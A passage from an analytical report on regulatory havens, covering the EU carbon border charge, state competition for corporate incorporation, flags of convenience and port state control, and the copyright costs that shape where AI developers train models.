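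From October 2023 to the end of 2025, the EU's carbon border rules only required importers to report emissions. The charge has applied since 1 January 2026, but nobody has paid it yet. Certificates for 2026 imports go on sale in February 2027, and the first declarations are due that September. In October 2025 the EU exempted anyone who imports less than 50 tonnes a year of the covered goods, which removes most importers but still covers nearly all of the emissions. The EU is phasing in the charge until 2034 as it withdraws free allowances from its own producers. For 2026, importers get a deduction that matches the allowances European firms still receive free, so they will pay for only part of the carbon in their goods.

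It is therefore much too early to say whether the charge prevents leakage. A European mill that exports gets no refund of its carbon costs at the border, so it can still lose foreign customers to a mill that pays none. A manufacturer can also avoid the charge by importing a finished steel product that isn't covered instead of the steel itself. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the charge to some of these products.

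### Which industries moved

If rich countries had been exporting their pollution on a large scale, their imports should have become dirtier as their own factories became cleaner. American manufacturing shifted towards cleaner industries between 1972 and 1994, but Ederington, Minier and Levinson found that American imports did too, and that tariff cuts had not affected polluting industries more than others. The shift in American manufacturing was therefore not mainly caused by dirty factories moving to countries that sold the goods back.

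The moves that researchers can trace to regulation are narrower. American battery recycling shifted partly to Mexico, as did some California furniture makers. Within the United States, new polluting plants were much less likely to open in counties with strict air rules, and existing plants there shrank. American multinationals under regulatory pressure at home grew somewhat larger abroad, mostly without favoring poor countries. Where economists can estimate a general response to higher pollution costs, it tends to be modest, such as a tenth less foreign investment when costs double, or a few percent more imports from poor countries.

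Differences in environmental rules move factories more easily between counties than between countries. A company that avoids a strict county can often build in the next one and keep its suppliers, customers, currency and courts, so it loses almost nothing by moving and even a modest saving is enough to decide where it builds. A company that moves abroad loses nearly all of those advantages.

Oil refineries, steel mills, chemical works and paper mills had the most to save by moving, but they mostly stayed. They needed capital, skilled workers and raw materials, which were abundant in countries with strict rules, and a company doesn't abandon a billion-dollar plant to save 1 or 2 percent of sales. Larger savings could change that. The share of American manufacturers' capital spending that went to pollution control rose from 2.8 percent in 1984 to 7 percent in 1993, and Copeland and Taylor expected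 regulation to affect trade more as such costs grew. Even then, the first to move would probably be firms whose plants are cheap to rebuild and whose products are cheap to ship.

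## Companies: what moved when firms could choose their corporate law

A steel mill that moves has to pay for a new plant and give up its suppliers and trained workers, while an American company can switch to a different corporate law with a shareholder vote and some paperwork. In the inequality for factories, the company's cost of moving and its lost location advantages would both be close to zero. Corporate law is therefore a good place to see what firms do when leaving is easy.

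### How a company takes its law from a state where it does no business

Corporate law governs a company's internal affairs, such as how shareholders elect directors, who has to approve a merger, and when an investor can sue a manager. In the United States, the state where a company is incorporated sets these rules, even if the company has no office there. An existing company can change its state of incorporation if its board and shareholders agree. According to Kahan (2023), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, the company usually does this by setting up a subsidiary in the new state and merging into it.

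The factories and staff stay where they are, and so do nearly all the company's other legal duties. A chemical company that switches from Ohio to Delaware still has to follow Ohio's rules on pollution at its Ohio plant. (A shipowner who changes a ship's flag does something similar, except that the flag also decides which safety rules apply.)

Delaware, a state of about a million people, is by far the most popular place to incorporate. In *Firms' Decisions Where to Incorporate*, Bebchuk and Cohen (2003) found that 58 percent of the 6,530 listed non-financial companies in their data were incorporated there at the end of 1999. New Jersey had been the leading state in the 1890s. Delaware copied much of New Jersey's law in 1899, and companies moved there after New Jersey tightened its rules in 1913. New Jersey repealed the changes within a few years but never regained its lead.

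Delaware has kept its lead partly through its Court of Chancery, where specialist judges decide corporate disputes without juries. Its existing popularity also helps, because lawyers all over the country know Delaware law, investors know what to expect from it, and its courts have already ruled on most of the questions a company is likely to face. Another state could quickly copy the statute, but not the century of rulings or the lawyers' familiarity with them.

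Delaware has good reason to look after this business, because companies incorporated there pay it an annual franchise tax. In *Where Do Firms Incorporate*, Becht, Mayer and Wagner (2007) put the tax at between 11 and 25 percent of the state's tax revenue from 1966 to 1996.

### To the bottom, to the top, or no race at all

In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that states were in a "race to the bottom" for incorporations. Managers strongly influence where a company incorporates, so a state that wants the revenue will write rules that favor managers over shareholders.

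Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that managers would suffer for choosing a bad law. If Delaware let managers enrich themselves, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. The companies would then struggle to raise money, and a rival could buy them cheaply and replace the managers. States therefore win incorporations, he argued, by writing laws that make companies more valuable. Roberta Romano of Yale became the best-known defender of this "race to the top". Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell reject this view in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law* (2002), but describe it as dominant among corporate law scholars.

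Takeovers are the hardest case for Winter's side. A hostile bidder usually offers shareholders more than the market price and then often fires the managers, so managers have an interest in laws that obstruct bids. Bebchuk and colleagues think competition between states fails shareholders only on issues like this one, where managers have a lot to lose. Kahan points out that the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Even Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, early supporters of the race to the top, agreed that managers regularly choose takeover defences that make the company less valuable. Kahan also doubts that managers could get a really harmful move past shareholders today, because large investment funds hold much of the stock and can hire advisers to tell them how to vote.

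Kahan and Kamar (2002), in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, argued that only Delaware was competing for incorporations, although both sides had assumed that many states were. Most states charged a low flat tax, or taxed companies on the business they did in the state regardless of where they were incorporated, so winning more incorporations would have brought in almost no revenue. Other states also had not taken the obvious step of setting up a court like Delaware's. In most of them this would have required a constitutional amendment, and trial lawyers would have opposed it because they want to keep juries.

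Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani agreed that only Delaware competes, but thought other states had given up because Delaware would quickly copy any improvement they made. Romano (2005) held that neither explanation satisfactorily accounted for what states do. The best evidence for her view is Nevada, which raised its maximum franchise tax from $85 to $11,100 in 2003 and offers managers unusually strong protection from lawsuits. By Kahan's account, it attracts 6 or 7 percent of the companies that incorporate outside their home state, which makes it a niche competitor far behind Delaware.

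### What a Delaware registration is worth

If firms move for better law, the stock market should value the law they move to. *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value* (2001), by Robert Daines, seemed to show that the market did value Delaware law. Daines compared companies by Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Delaware companies had a significantly higher Q than similar companies incorporated elsewhere.

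Subramanian (2004), in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect*, refined Daines's method and found the premium only among small companies, and only from 1991 to 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98 percent of his sample by size, had no premium in any year from 1991 to 2002.

Other researchers generally found that a company's share price rises by around 1 percent when it announces a move. Bebchuk and colleagues give two reasons not to read much into this. Companies often move when other things are changing, for instance when a takeover has become more likely, and the share price may be responding to those changes. Companies that pick Delaware also differ from those that don't, so a higher value may be the reason they chose it rather than a result of the choice. They add that even a real premium wouldn't prove that competition works, because if every state wrote its law to please managers, Delaware's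 could still be the best of several poor options.

Robert Anderson and Jeffrey Manns devised a cleverer test. When companies from two different states merge, one company's assets come under the other state's law. Returns were about the same whether the assets moved into Delaware or out of it. This suggests that most companies gain little from a better corporate law, but switching costs so little that a small gain could still be enough to move them.

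Many companies don't switch, however. Bebchuk and Cohen found that the location of a company's headquarters matters a great deal to where it incorporates, even though it can choose any state and its choice has no effect on where it does business. California kept 22 percent of the companies with headquarters there, but attracted only ten companies from other states, or 0.2 percent of those that incorporated outside their home state. Indiana kept 70 percent of its own companies and Minnesota 75 percent. Most companies that didn't incorporate in Delaware incorporated in their home state.

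Cost is part of the reason, since a company that leaves may need a second law firm and has to pay Delaware's fees. But these costs are trivial for the hundred largest American companies, and a quarter of them also stayed home. Bebchuk and Cohen found that large companies were more likely to stay if their state was small, which suggests that they hoped for friendly treatment from local judges and officials. Local lawyers probably play a part too, because they lose work when a client leaves.

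Researchers disagree about whether home states can also keep companies by changing their law. Bebchuk and Cohen estimate that a state that passed all the standard anti-takeover laws kept 49 percent of its local companies, instead of the 23 percent it would otherwise have kept. In later work, Ofer Eldar and Lorenzo Magnolfi found that listed companies tended to avoid states with strong anti-takeover laws, and Kahan doubts that these laws matter much, because companies can already block hostile bids with defences of their own.

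### Centros and the English company in Munich

European companies had much less choice until 1999. Most EU countries followed the "real seat" principle, under which a company had to use the law of the country where it had its headquarters. Britain followed the incorporation principle, as American states do.

Two Danes living in Denmark set up a British company, Centros Ltd, mainly to avoid Denmark's minimum capital rule, which required founders to put a set sum into a new company. The Danish authorities refused to register a branch because Centros planned to do business only in Denmark. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in the founders' favour (Gerner-Beuerle, Mucciarelli and colleagues, 2017, *Why Do Businesses Incorporate in other EU Member States*). Further rulings in 2002 and 2003 removed most of the remaining doubt.

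The rulings worked like an experiment, because they gave founders in the EU a choice and changed nothing for founders elsewhere. Becht and colleagues examined more than two million companies registered in Britain between 1997 and 2006. They counted a company as foreign if its directors lived abroad, and checked whether its British address was just a letterbox by counting the other companies that used it. Registrations from other EU countries rose from about 4,400 a year to about 28,000, with no similar jump from outside the EU.

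Price explains most of the rise. Starting a private limited company required €38,500 in Austria, of which €35,000 was capital the company kept, compared with €427 in Britain. Registrations grew most from countries with high minimum capital and high set-up costs, while the number of procedures and the waiting time made no measurable difference. Agents in Germany and the Netherlands handled the forms, so founders didn't need to know English law.

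One of the companies was Munich Stylist Limited, a hairdresser's in Munich with a registered office in Huddersfield, England. Its director, and presumably its customers, lived in Bavaria. Incorporating in Britain changed how much money the founder of such a company needed to start, but the company was still subject to German tax, insolvency law and rules on worker representation. Twenty years after the ruling, according to *The Illusion of Motion*, very few large companies used the law of an EU country where they didn't also have their headquarters, and there was little sign of a European Delaware.

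Britain had not set out to attract any of these companies, so a country can become a haven without competing to be one. Britain's rules were older than the ruling and meant for British founders, and EU law forbids the kind of franchise tax that Delaware collects.

### What happened when home countries loosened their rules

France abolished its €7,500 minimum capital requirement for private companies in 2003. Over the following year, about a fifth of new private companies in the Paris area started with less than that, and the number of French founders incorporating in Britain grew much more slowly than the number of Germans. Becht and colleagues attribute the difference to the reform. Hornuf and Lindner (2014), in *The End of Regulatory Competition in European Company Law*, count at least ten major reforms in nine EU countries after Centros, most of which cut the minimum capital. When Germany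 reformed its law in November 2008, the justice ministry said that the cheaper English Limited had put the German company form at a disadvantage.

The German dates don't fit the explanation that founders who had left came home because governments matched the British offer. Ruehl (2013) reports in *Ringe on Regulatory Competition in Corporate Law in the European Union* that the legal scholar Wolf-Georg Ringe found the English Limited had been falling out of favour in Germany since early 2006, well over two years before Germany reformed its law. The Limited declined similarly in Austria, which had not reformed its law.

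Hornuf and Lindner think many founders had compared the cost of starting a company but not the cost of running one. A German business with an English company had to keep accounts in both countries and pay for translations, and English officials were much stricter than others about late filings. Of the 48,103 companies with head offices in Germany that had incorporated in England between 2004 and 2011, 72 percent had closed or were in default by February 2012. The share of private limited companies in Germany that took the English form fell from about one in five at the peak to just over 1 percent by 2011. Some governments seem to have decided they had overreacted, since Hungary restored its old minimum in 2014.

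### Leaving Delaware for Texas and Nevada

In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down a $56 billion pay package that Tesla had given its chief executive, Elon Musk. Tesla's shareholders voted that June to move the company's incorporation to Texas, and lawyers began to talk of "DExit", a wider move of companies out of Delaware.

In March 2025, Delaware passed SB 21, which made it harder for shareholders to sue over deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. A shareholder with less than a third of the votes now generally doesn't count as controlling. *State Competition*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, calls these the most sweeping changes to the state's corporate law in fifty years and says the legislature wanted to protect Delaware's dominant position. Texas and Nevada also amended their laws in 2025 to attract companies.

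Counts of the departures differ because they cover different things. *The State of US Reincorporation in 2025* (Nolledo, Wenger and Wendt, 2025) covers proposals in that year's proxy season, when most companies hold their annual meetings. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* covers only completed moves by companies worth at least $250 million. Daily Journal's *The Race for Corporate America* covers announced moves to Texas and Nevada from any state, and Law360's *More Companies Look To Leave Delaware For Texas In 2026* covers proposals to move from Delaware to Texas.

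| Period | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 | 21 large companies left Delaware | Analysis Group |
| First half of 2026 | 12 large companies left Delaware, 7 for Texas and 5 for Nevada | Analysis Group |
| 2025 proxy season | 18 companies proposed leaving Delaware, 13 for Nevada and 2 for Texas | Nolledo and colleagues |
| 2026 proxy season, partial | 17 companies proposed leaving Delaware for Texas; shareholders approved 11 | Law360 |
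| All of 2025 | 36 announced moves to Texas and Nevada | Daily Journal |
| 2026, to July | 29 announced moves to Texas and Nevada | Daily Journal |

Companies have been leaving Delaware faster since it changed its law, though nobody can say how many more would have left without the amendments. The departures are still few. More than half of American listed companies are incorporated in Delaware, according to Taft's *Is the Reincorporation of Public Companies Away From Delaware (DEXIT) a Thing*, and at the end of June 2026 there were 3,579 listed companies with American headquarters worth over $250 million. If more than half of these large companies are also incorporated in Delaware, the 33 departures in two and a half years come to less than 2 percent of its total. Five large companies moved in.

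The pattern is similar among new companies, with one very large exception. Delaware's share of large stock market debuts fell from over 80 percent to 77 percent in 2025, then rose to 87 percent in the first half of 2026. By company value, however, its share in that half-year was only 7 percent, because SpaceX, worth $1.77 trillion, chose Texas. Smaller companies may be less likely to choose Delaware. *DExit* (2026) reports different figures for 2025, with Delaware's share of debuts just under 62 percent and Nevada's nearly 17 percent.

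Foley & Lardner found that most companies proposing to leave Delaware between January 2024 and March 2026 had a founder or another shareholder in control. Such a shareholder has the votes to approve a move and the most to gain from fewer lawsuits. Michael Dell held 78 percent of the votes when Dell Technologies reincorporated in Texas. Archer Aviation, an aircraft maker, tried to move in June 2026 but failed with 31 percent support. Among existing companies that put a move to a vote in the second half of 2025, 81 percent cited the legal environment, 50 percent cited Delaware's taxes and fees, and 25 percent cited their business operations, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026).

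The largest moves also mostly brought companies' registration to their home states, which is not what someone looking for havens would expect. Tesla, Dell and ExxonMobil (which left New Jersey) already had their headquarters in Texas when they moved their registration there. The property company Simon moved its registration to its home state of Indiana. Datadog, a New York software company that chose Nevada, comes closer to a firm shopping for a lenient law, but there is no sign that it moved its engineers there.

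### Booked profits and real work

Multinational companies do with their profits what the Munich hairdresser did, on a much larger scale. A company can transfer a patent or brand to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, and its other subsidiaries then pay that one to use it. The profit appears in the low-tax country while the research, manufacturing and sales go on elsewhere.

Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022), in *The Missing Profits of Nations*, measured profit shifting by comparing profits with wages. In tax havens, local companies make roughly 30 to 40 cents of profit for every dollar of wages. Foreign companies in Ireland report $8 for every dollar of wages. If they had moved real work to Ireland to match their profits, they would be paying far more in wages there. Heavier use of machinery explains at most a tenth of the gap between foreign and local companies in havens. Tørsløv and colleagues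 estimate that in 2015 multinationals shifted 36 percent of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens.

Governments responded to this partly by cutting tax rates. The average corporate tax rate around the world fell from 49 percent in 1985 to 24 percent in 2018, partly because of competition for profits and investment. Governments also tried to remove the incentive to shift profits. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to a minimum tax, under which a company's home country can collect the difference if a haven taxes it too little.

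Copyright is territorial, so an AI developer seeking a more permissive law would have to do at least its copying abroad. The history of companies suggests it would move little else, since founders and multinationals moved little real work to the places where they registered companies or booked profits. Threats to leave may influence governments more than actual departures do. Delaware rewrote its law when only a few large companies had left, and Germany reformed its company law when the English Limited was already in decline. Legislators now hear similar warnings about AI and copyright, and some may loosen the law before anyone knows how many developers would leave.

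## Ships: what flags of convenience did to fleets and to safety

A ship on the high seas isn't in any country, so it is governed mostly by the law of its flag. Reflagging a ship therefore changes much more than reincorporating a company, which changes little besides its corporate law. Reflagging is about as easy, and shipowners have done it on a far larger scale than manufacturers ever moved factories.

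### What a flag decides

Every merchant ship must register in a country, its flag state, according to *Shipping fleet statistics* (2026), a British government release. The flag state's law applies on board, from criminal law to the crew's contracts. The flag state must also inspect the ship and certify that it meets international conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions. Most of these conventions come from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency. The flag state charges registration fees and an annual tax, usually based on the ship's size rather than its profits.

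Panama and Liberia have ratified the main conventions, so their ships are formally subject to the same standards as Norway's. Flag states differ in how strictly they check compliance, whom they let owners hire, and what they charge.

International law requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but doesn't define the term. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled, in the case of the tanker *Saiga*, that other countries can't refuse to recognise a ship's nationality because the link is missing. A Greek owner with no office, crew or cargo in Liberia can therefore fly Liberia's flag.

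### How Panama and Liberia built their fleets

An *open registry* accepts foreign-owned ships with few conditions about nationality. Critics, above all the seafarers' unions, call its flag a *flag of convenience*. Panama's registry was the first to attract many ships. Some American owners switched to its flag in the 1920s, including one who wanted to serve alcohol on two liners during Prohibition, and more followed in the 1930s to avoid American wages and labour rules. Liberia opened its registry in 1948 with the help of Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state. By the late 1960s, Liberia's registry was larger than Britain's.

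The biggest saving is usually on wages, because an open registry lets the owner hire the whole crew from lower-wage countries. The US Maritime Administration estimated in 2011 that an American-flagged ship cost about 2.7 times as much to run as a comparable foreign-flagged one, mostly because of the crew. The gap is smaller for most other rich countries. Owners also save tax, typically by putting each ship into its own small company in a low-tax country.

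If we apply the inequality for factories to ships, the cost of moving is the fee and paperwork for changing a ship's flag. The owner loses no location advantages, because the ship still carries the same cargo between the same ports. For decades hardly any port treated a ship worse because of its flag, so there was nothing like a border charge. The main exception was coastal trade, which many countries reserve for ships under their own flag. Indonesia does this, and only 12 percent of Indonesian-owned tonnage flies a foreign flag.

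UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), the UN trade body's yearly survey, puts the share of world tonnage under a foreign flag at 70 percent on 1 January 2025. Tonnage here means deadweight, the weight a ship can carry. The share was 88 percent for Greece, the largest owner, 84 percent for Japan and 61 percent for China. Not all of these ships fly flags of convenience, since a mainland Chinese ship registered in Hong Kong also counts as foreign-flagged. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* gives a narrower measure, with the ten largest open registries holding 55 percent of world tonnage.

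At the start of 2026, ships registered in Liberia could carry 447 million tons, those in Panama 350 million and those in the Marshall Islands 318 million, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). Together they made up about 44 percent of the world fleet's 2.53 billion tons. By September, Panama's fleet had shrunk 15 percent in the year, measured by the ships' size instead of their carrying capacity, and the Marshall Islands had passed it, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry* (2026).

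Nothing comparable has happened with factories. Delaware holds a similar share of American listed companies, but it is doubtful that lax law draws them there. In shipping, cheaper and looser rules did become a main reason owners choose a registry, so the pollution haven hypothesis is close to true, but only for registration. Greek owners still run their ships from Greece, and trade routes still follow the cargo.

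### What happens when a ship reaches a strict port

In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker under the Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. France had no say in how Liberia supervised the ship. In 1982, fourteen European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU). It now has 28 members, including Canada, though it suspended Russia in 2022. Similar agreements cover most of the world's other coasts.

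A country can refuse to let a dangerous ship leave its port because the ship is inside its territory. Inspectors apply the international conventions, not their own country's domestic rules, even to a ship whose flag state never ratified those conventions.

Suppose a 25-year-old cargo ship under the flag of Comoros is heading for Rotterdam. Before it arrives, a shared database gives it a risk rating based on its type, age and flag, the company that manages it, the private body that certified it and its past inspection results. High-risk ships are inspected every five or six months, while low-risk ships can go two or three years without an inspection. An officer boards, checks the certificates and walks round the ship. If something looks wrong, the officer inspects more closely and records each *deficiency*, such as a fire door that doesn't shut.

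The owner can fix minor faults later. For a serious fault, the officer *detains* the ship, which can't sail, and so earns nothing, until the fault is fixed. If no yard nearby can do the work, the port may let the ship go to a repair yard elsewhere. All ports in the region ban a ship that is detained too often, leaves without permission or doesn't go to the repair yard. The first ban lasts at least three months, and later bans last longer.

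Members of the Paris MoU made 16,474 inspections in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They found deficiencies in 60 percent of inspections, detained ships 688 times and banned 19 ships. Of the 45 bans between 2023 and 2025, 33 were for repeated detentions.

The Paris MoU also publishes the results by flag, on a White, a Grey and a Black List. It treats a detention rate of 7 percent as the most it will allow, and then asks whether a flag's record over three years is clearly better or clearly worse than that. The two limits are

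N × p ± (0.5 + z × √(N × p × (1 − p)))

where N is the number of inspections, p is 0.07, and z is 1.645, which gives 95 percent certainty. Inspectors boarded Panamanian ships 5,731 times, so a 7 percent rate would have meant 401 detentions, and the limits come out at 369 and 433. Panama had 338, below the lower limit, which puts it on the White List. Above the upper limit it would have been on the Black List, and anything between is Grey.

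| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Bahamas | 1,604 | 40 | 2.5% | White |
| Greece | 544 | 15 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| South Korea | 219 | 9 | 4.1% | Grey |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
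| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

South Korea is on the Grey List even though its detention rate is lower than Panama's. It has had so few inspections that its good record could be luck, while Panama's record is long enough to show that its rate is below 7 percent. The White List is therefore a fairly low bar, and people who treat it as a mark of quality are reading too much into it.

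Ships under a White List flag can qualify as low-risk if the flag state has also gone through an IMO audit. A Black List flag brings more inspections, more delays and a quicker ban. This gives owners who trade with Europe a reason to leave a bad registry, which loses their fees when they go. In effect, port states penalize bad flags at the border without requiring owners to return to their home registries.

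### Whether the large open registries improved

Tony Alderton and Nik Winchester of Cardiff University compared ship casualties by flag for 1997 to 1999. Flags of convenience as a group had worse records than national flags, but their records varied widely, and the newer registries tended to be the worst. They attributed this to competition, since a new registry has little to offer owners except less supervision, while an established one has a reputation and a big fleet to lose.

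In *Flagging Standards* (2006), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre found that the open registries that raised their standards did so where others could shut their ships out. Port inspectors could do this, and so could the seafarers' unions, because dockers in some countries refused to handle ships whose owners hadn't signed a union agreement on pay. Standards ended up above what the laxest flags offered and below what the traditional maritime countries had required.

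The current lists fit both accounts. None of the ten Black List flags is a big open registry, and most are small registries such as Togo, Palau and Vanuatu. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registries each have at most one bad mark on the International Chamber of Shipping's 19 measures, although the Chamber represents shipowners. Liberia and Panama still have higher detention rates than the Paris average, which was 4.18 percent in 2025. Part of the difference comes from the kinds of ships they register. Inspectors detained general cargo ships in nearly 7 percent of inspections and container ships in 2 percent, and Panama's ships are older and smaller than Liberia's.

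Panama shows how the pressure works. After falling to the Grey List, it returned to the White List by screening new ships more strictly and inspecting risky ones before they reached Europe. It lost about 5 percent of its tonnage over that period, according to The Maritime Executive, a trade magazine. Lloyd's List, the shipping newspaper, reports that Panama also set age limits and removed ships that had been evading sanctions. Its registry depended on volume, but it gave up some tonnage to keep access to European ports. The much larger fall in tonnage in 2026 may have other causes.

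The effect of inspections on safety itself is harder to measure. Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff (2008) followed ships through Swedish inspections and found that the number of deficiencies fell by about 63 percent from one inspection to the next. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because inspectors tend to catch a ship when it is in unusually bad shape. According to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, the Tokyo MoU, the agreement for Asia and the Pacific, says that falling casualty rates in its region correlate strongly with detention rates and prove that inspection works. But the Tokyo MoU is judging its own work, and newer ships and better navigation equipment would also have cut casualties.

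Detention rates don't measure danger directly either, since inspectors seek out bad ships. Even so, the recent trend in Europe is poor. The rate was about 3 percent in 2019 and has risen every year since 2023. The Paris MoU could not trace the increase to any one kind of fault.

### The private inspectors and the insurers

Liberia and Panama could not have surveyed thousands of ships with their own officials, so they rely on *classification societies*. These are private bodies, such as Lloyd's Register and the Norwegian firm DNV, that set technical standards for hulls and engines and check ships against them. Most flag states also authorise these societies to do official safety surveys. A small country can therefore run a large registry to a decent standard by hiring the same surveyors that Norway uses.

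Shipowners pay the classification societies that certify their ships and can take their business elsewhere, which weakens the system. The *Erika*, a Maltese-flagged tanker that broke in two off Brittany in 1999, had valid certificates from the Italian society RINA, and French courts later held RINA partly responsible for the spill. In 2018, port inspectors linked 97 of the 566 ship detentions in the Paris MoU region to the work of such organisations, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*.

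The Paris MoU now ranks the societies too, with a stricter allowance of 2 percent. Between 2023 and 2025, inspectors blamed DNV for 26 detentions in 18,350 inspections and the Bulgarian Register of Shipping for 11 in 273. An owner who picks a lenient society gets a higher risk rating and more inspections.

Insurers add a second check. Mutual associations of shipowners, known as P&I clubs, insure about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage against claims such as oil pollution. They normally cover a ship only if an approved classification society has certified it, and a tanker needs proof of insurance to enter most ports. The clubs also watch the port lists. In July 2026 Steamship Mutual sent its members the new flag and society rankings in *Paris MoU Annual Report 2025 Published* (2026). Banks that lend against ships usually ask for the same certificates and insurance.

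An owner who wants a loan, insurance and cargo for Rotterdam therefore needs a reputable classification society and an acceptable flag, even if the flag state enforces few rules. These checks work only on owners who want those things.

### Tankers that stopped needing strict ports

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments restricted trade in Russian oil, and from that December they barred their own insurers and shipping firms from handling it above a set price. Much of the trade moved to the *shadow fleet*. UNCTAD describes it as mostly older, poorly maintained tankers that have unclear ownership and lack insurance, some of which have not had a recent inspection. They carry oil for sanctioned countries, including Iran, mostly to buyers in Asia.

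As each registry closed to these ships, they moved to a lower-ranked one. The Maritime Executive's *Russia's Shadow Fleet Increases False Flags to Evade Sanctions* reports that 46 registries have flagged shadow tankers carrying Russian oil since the invasion, and that the seafarers' unions class 23 of those registries as flags of convenience. Six registries that had never flagged a ship carrying Russian oil before the war each acquired at least ten such ships. This is the pattern Alderton and Winchester described, in which newcomers take the ships that established registries no longer want.

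When the small registries came under pressure as well, many owners turned to *false flags*, which are claims to a nationality that the country concerned never granted. Some owners use forged certificates in the names of real registries, and others buy papers from fake registries with convincing websites. The analytics firm Windward has identified 22 fraudulent registries, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (2026). One operator offered the flag of Matthew Island, an uninhabited island in the Pacific.

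The IMO listed 470 falsely flagged ships at the end of 2025 and 587 in late November 2026, the second figure coming from *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026). That is about half a percent of the world's merchant ships, and the IMO can list only those that somebody has reported. Not all of these ships carry sanctioned oil, but Windward calculates that around 90 percent of tankers using fraudulent registries are under Western sanctions.

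Port state control has little power over these ships. An inspector in Rotterdam has leverage over a tanker because its owner wants to unload there. Once the EU has barred the tanker from its ports, the owner loses nothing in Europe by flying a worse flag, skipping repairs or letting the insurance lapse. The tanker still needs a port that will accept it, but that port can be outside the EU. The Paris MoU warns that such ships pass along its members' coasts without stopping at a port, and so fall outside its inspections.

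The owners of these ships wanted to carry forbidden oil, and poor safety came with that trade, so lax safety rules did not draw the ships away. The shadow fleet is better evidence of the limits of port control, which restored standards among ships that needed to enter strict ports but left a second tier that served other customers. Any rule that works by controlling access to a market, including one for AI models, has the same limit.

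Governments can still act at sea in some cases. Sanctions do not automatically give them the right to board a foreign ship, according to the conflict-monitoring group ACLED (2026). But the law of the sea lets a warship board a vessel that it reasonably suspects of having no nationality, and a ship under a false flag has none. Western forces intercepted nine such tankers in about eight weeks up to early February 2026, according to Schuler (2026) in *Western Seizures Drive Sanctioned Tankers Back to Russian Registry*. On 1 December an EU naval force boarded the *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it was stateless.

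Owners have responded by moving tankers to the Russian flag. Windward counted about 60 that switched in the first half of 2026. Because the flag is genuine, these ships are no longer stateless, and European coastal states lose their best legal ground for boarding them, according to ICDS's *Under the Russian Flag* (2026). For years Russia had kept its own flag off these ships to avoid responsibility for them.

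The ships still endanger countries that can't inspect them. A false flag voids a ship's insurance, according to CREA's *Flags of inconvenience* (2025), so if one of these tankers breaks up off a European coast, taxpayers there may have to pay for the clean-up.

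## What copyright costs a developer, and what else decides where it trains

Many shipowners changed flags because they saved a great deal and gave up almost nothing. For AI training, the first term of the inequality for factories is the amount a permissive copyright regime saves. A developer in a strict country can license the works, paying both the owners and the staff who find them and negotiate. Or it can copy without permission and accept the risk of damages and the uncertainty about how a court will rule. A sensible developer picks the cheaper option, so moving saves it at most the cost of that option.

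### Licence fees and the cost of finding owners

Few licence prices are public. Reddit stopped letting crawlers take its users' posts without authorisation and then signed deals with OpenAI and Google. Press reports in 2024 put the Google deal at about $60 million a year. That year HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a book to let an AI company train on their work for three years, and the publisher was to receive the same amount.

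The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an assessment of how different copyright laws would affect the British economy, finds that most reported licensing deals are between large copyright owners and large developers. These deals mainly cover material that isn't freely available to the public, such as private archives and pages behind paywalls. Such a licence buys access as well as permission. A developer training in Tokyo may not need Reddit's permission under Japanese copyright law, but it still needs Reddit to let its crawlers in.

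Owners are also closing pages that used to be open. The UK government cites an estimate that 79 percent of the top news sites have some protection against AI crawlers. Cloudflare, which provides infrastructure for websites, has started blocking AI crawlers by default unless the AI company pays. As more of the web closes, a lenient copyright law helps developers less.

For the pages that remain open, working out whom to pay may cost more than the fees. *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit in which about 65 percent of public AI datasets had missing, wrong or ambiguous licence information. In LAION-5B, which contains more than five billion captioned pictures, fewer than one entry in a thousand records a licence. If tracing the owner of each picture took $1 of staff time, the search would cost more than $5 billion before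 any licence fees.

Official records don't help much because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works, as Joe Mullin pointed out on the technology site Techdirt in June 2026. Mullin was arguing against a Californian bill that would make developers list the registered works they train on. A developer could skip every work with an unclear owner, but Cooper and colleagues think the remaining works would very likely be an unrepresentative sample, and a model trained on them would probably be worse.

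Collective licences would cut these costs, because one organisation signs on behalf of many owners. Radio stations have long paid for music this way. Organisations of British authors and publishers are preparing such a licence for AI training, according to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*.

### What American judges have decided

A developer that copies without permission in the United States relies on fair use, and two federal judges in San Francisco gave that defence some support in June 2025.

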